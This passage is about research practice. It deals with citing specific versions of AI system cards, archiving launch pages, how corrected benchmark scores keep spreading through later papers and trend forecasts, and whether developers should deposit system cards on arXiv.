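The aim of a more precise citation is an old one. *Going, Going, Still There*, a paper about an archiving service called WebCite, argues that readers should ideally see exactly the version that the author saw. For the 13% score, a full reference could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Author and title | OpenAI, *OpenAI o1 System Card* |
| Version | 49-page PDF dated December 5, 2024 |
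| Place | Section 4.4, page 17 |
| Checkpoint | o1-near-final-checkpoint, as named in the section that OpenAI added to the web page on December 19, 2024 |
| Test conditions | 12 attempts per challenge, with up to 60 rounds of tool use in each |
| Original address | The address of the PDF on OpenAI's server |
| Archived copy | The address of a snapshot, with its date and time |
| Access date | The day the author read the PDF |
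| Hash | The SHA-256 hash of the file |

The score and the checkpoint come from different documents, so the reference has to mention both. An author with only the PDF could write "near-final model, checkpoint not named".

Readers need the address of the archived copy, but Klein and colleagues recommend giving the original address too. If the archive shuts down, readers can use the original address and the date to look for a snapshot in another archive. They can also use it to see how the page has changed since it was archived.

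Many journals limit the length of references, and many readers never look at them, so the most important qualification belongs in the paper's own text. Instead of "o1 solves 13% of collegiate-level hacking challenges", a researcher could write: "In OpenAI's tests, a near-final checkpoint of o1 solved 13% of collegiate-level hacking challenges within 12 attempts each. OpenAI did not publish a score for the released model." This is longer, but a reader who copies the first sentence into another paper will copy its qualification too.

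Authors should save a copy of the page when they read it. Someone who took a score from the Astra launch post on the evening of September 3 and archived the page two days later could have saved a version that contradicted their paper, because OpenAI had changed several of the numbers back by then. Relying on archives to have saved the page by chance is also risky. Klein and colleagues looked for snapshots within three time windows around an article's publication and found hardly any in the shortest.

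Several services, including the Internet Archive and Perma.cc, save a page on request. WebCite was a pioneer of this approach, but Klein and colleagues report that it had little success. They suggest that authors either didn't know about the problem or didn't want to take an extra step. Their group therefore built an experimental extension for Zotero, a reference manager, that archives a page when the author bookmarks it. This would suit launch posts well, since it saves the text at about the time the author reads it.

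### How an outdated score spreads

When a developer corrects a score on its own page, the old score remains in papers that copied it. The account below is inferred from how researchers build on each other's tables and does not describe a documented case.

Suppose a researcher copies a score from a launch post into a table comparing ten models. A second researcher cites the table for that score in a review, and a third uses the review to estimate how fast models are improving. If the developer then corrects the launch post and adds an excellent changelog, readers of the review will probably never see the correction, because the review doesn't cite the launch post.

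If each of the three researchers had a 20% chance of finding the correction on the developer's current page before publishing, the chance that none of them would find it would be 0.8³, or about 51%. This assumes the chances are independent, which they probably aren't, since all three researchers may be less likely to check a table that looks carefully compiled.

The harm from using an old value depends on how researchers use it. An error of 10 points in one score changes an average of 20 scores by only half a point, but in a ranking it could move a model from third place to first. Researchers can also count one measurement twice if they treat different published versions of a score as separate tests. Averaging o1-preview's two StrongReject scores, 0.84 and 0.66, would give 0.75, which appears in neither copy of the card.

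Trend estimates are particularly sensitive to errors in the newest scores. Researchers often describe progress by a doubling time. If a measure of ability grows from *h*₁ to *h*₂ over a period *t*, the doubling time is:

*t* / log₂(*h*₂/*h*₁)

Suppose one model can complete tasks that take a person 1 hour, and a model released 12 months later can complete tasks that take 8 hours. Task length has doubled three times, so the doubling time is 4 months. If the evaluator later lowers the second value by 20%, to 6.4 hours, the doubling time rises to about 4.5 months. Continuing the original trend for another year gives 64 hours, while continuing the corrected trend gives about 41 hours. The 20% correction lowers the forecast by 36% because it reduces both the starting point and the rate of growth.

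An error that inflated both models' values by the same proportion would leave the doubling time unchanged, so a forecaster can't work out a new doubling time from METR's correction of "up to 20%" alone.

Researchers can limit the spread of incorrect scores by publishing the data behind their tables, with the source, version and access date for every score. Anyone who learns of a correction can then find the affected entries and repeat the calculation. Software can do part of this extra work. Mamirov and colleagues built a system that searches public sources for documentation about a model and has three language models grade how complete it is. Grading 50 models cost less than $3, so grading them monthly would cost under $36 a year. The system doesn't verify scores, but a similar tool could check whether the numbers in a table still match the developer's pages, though a person would still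 have to decide which value was right.

### Should developers deposit system cards on arXiv?

If a developer deposited each version of a system card on arXiv, authors could cite an exact text with a short reference, because later versions wouldn't overwrite it. This would take little extra work, since the developer has already written the document. Because the o1 card is on arXiv, *ARES* could have removed much of the ambiguity in its citation by adding a version number.

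However, a deposit preserves the text of a claim without checking whether it is true. If OpenAI had deposited the Astra card at launch, the misconfigured HealthBench results would have become a permanent part of version 1. A weaker objection is that readers might trust a card too much because a reference to it looks like one to a research paper. Every preprint has the same problem, and researchers generally know that preprints have not passed peer review.

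Permanence is a more serious problem if a card contains dangerous details, because withdrawing a preprint leaves its earlier versions available. The developer would need to review the text for hazards before depositing it, which is sensible anyway because other people may save the file on launch day.

The owner of a document can also upload it to a general repository such as Zenodo or Figshare and receive a DOI. Klein and colleagues consider it an open question how far such sites will serve as long-term archives. These sites are meant for people depositing their own work, so a researcher who wants to preserve a company's card would normally use a web archive instead.

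A deposit also adds another official copy that can differ from the others. The developer can reduce this risk by linking from its own page to the numbered version and depositing a new version with every revision. It should make the first deposit on launch day. If OpenAI had first deposited the o1 card after adding the section on checkpoints, the version history would have started with the corrected text, and readers would still need someone else's copy to see what the company published on December 5.
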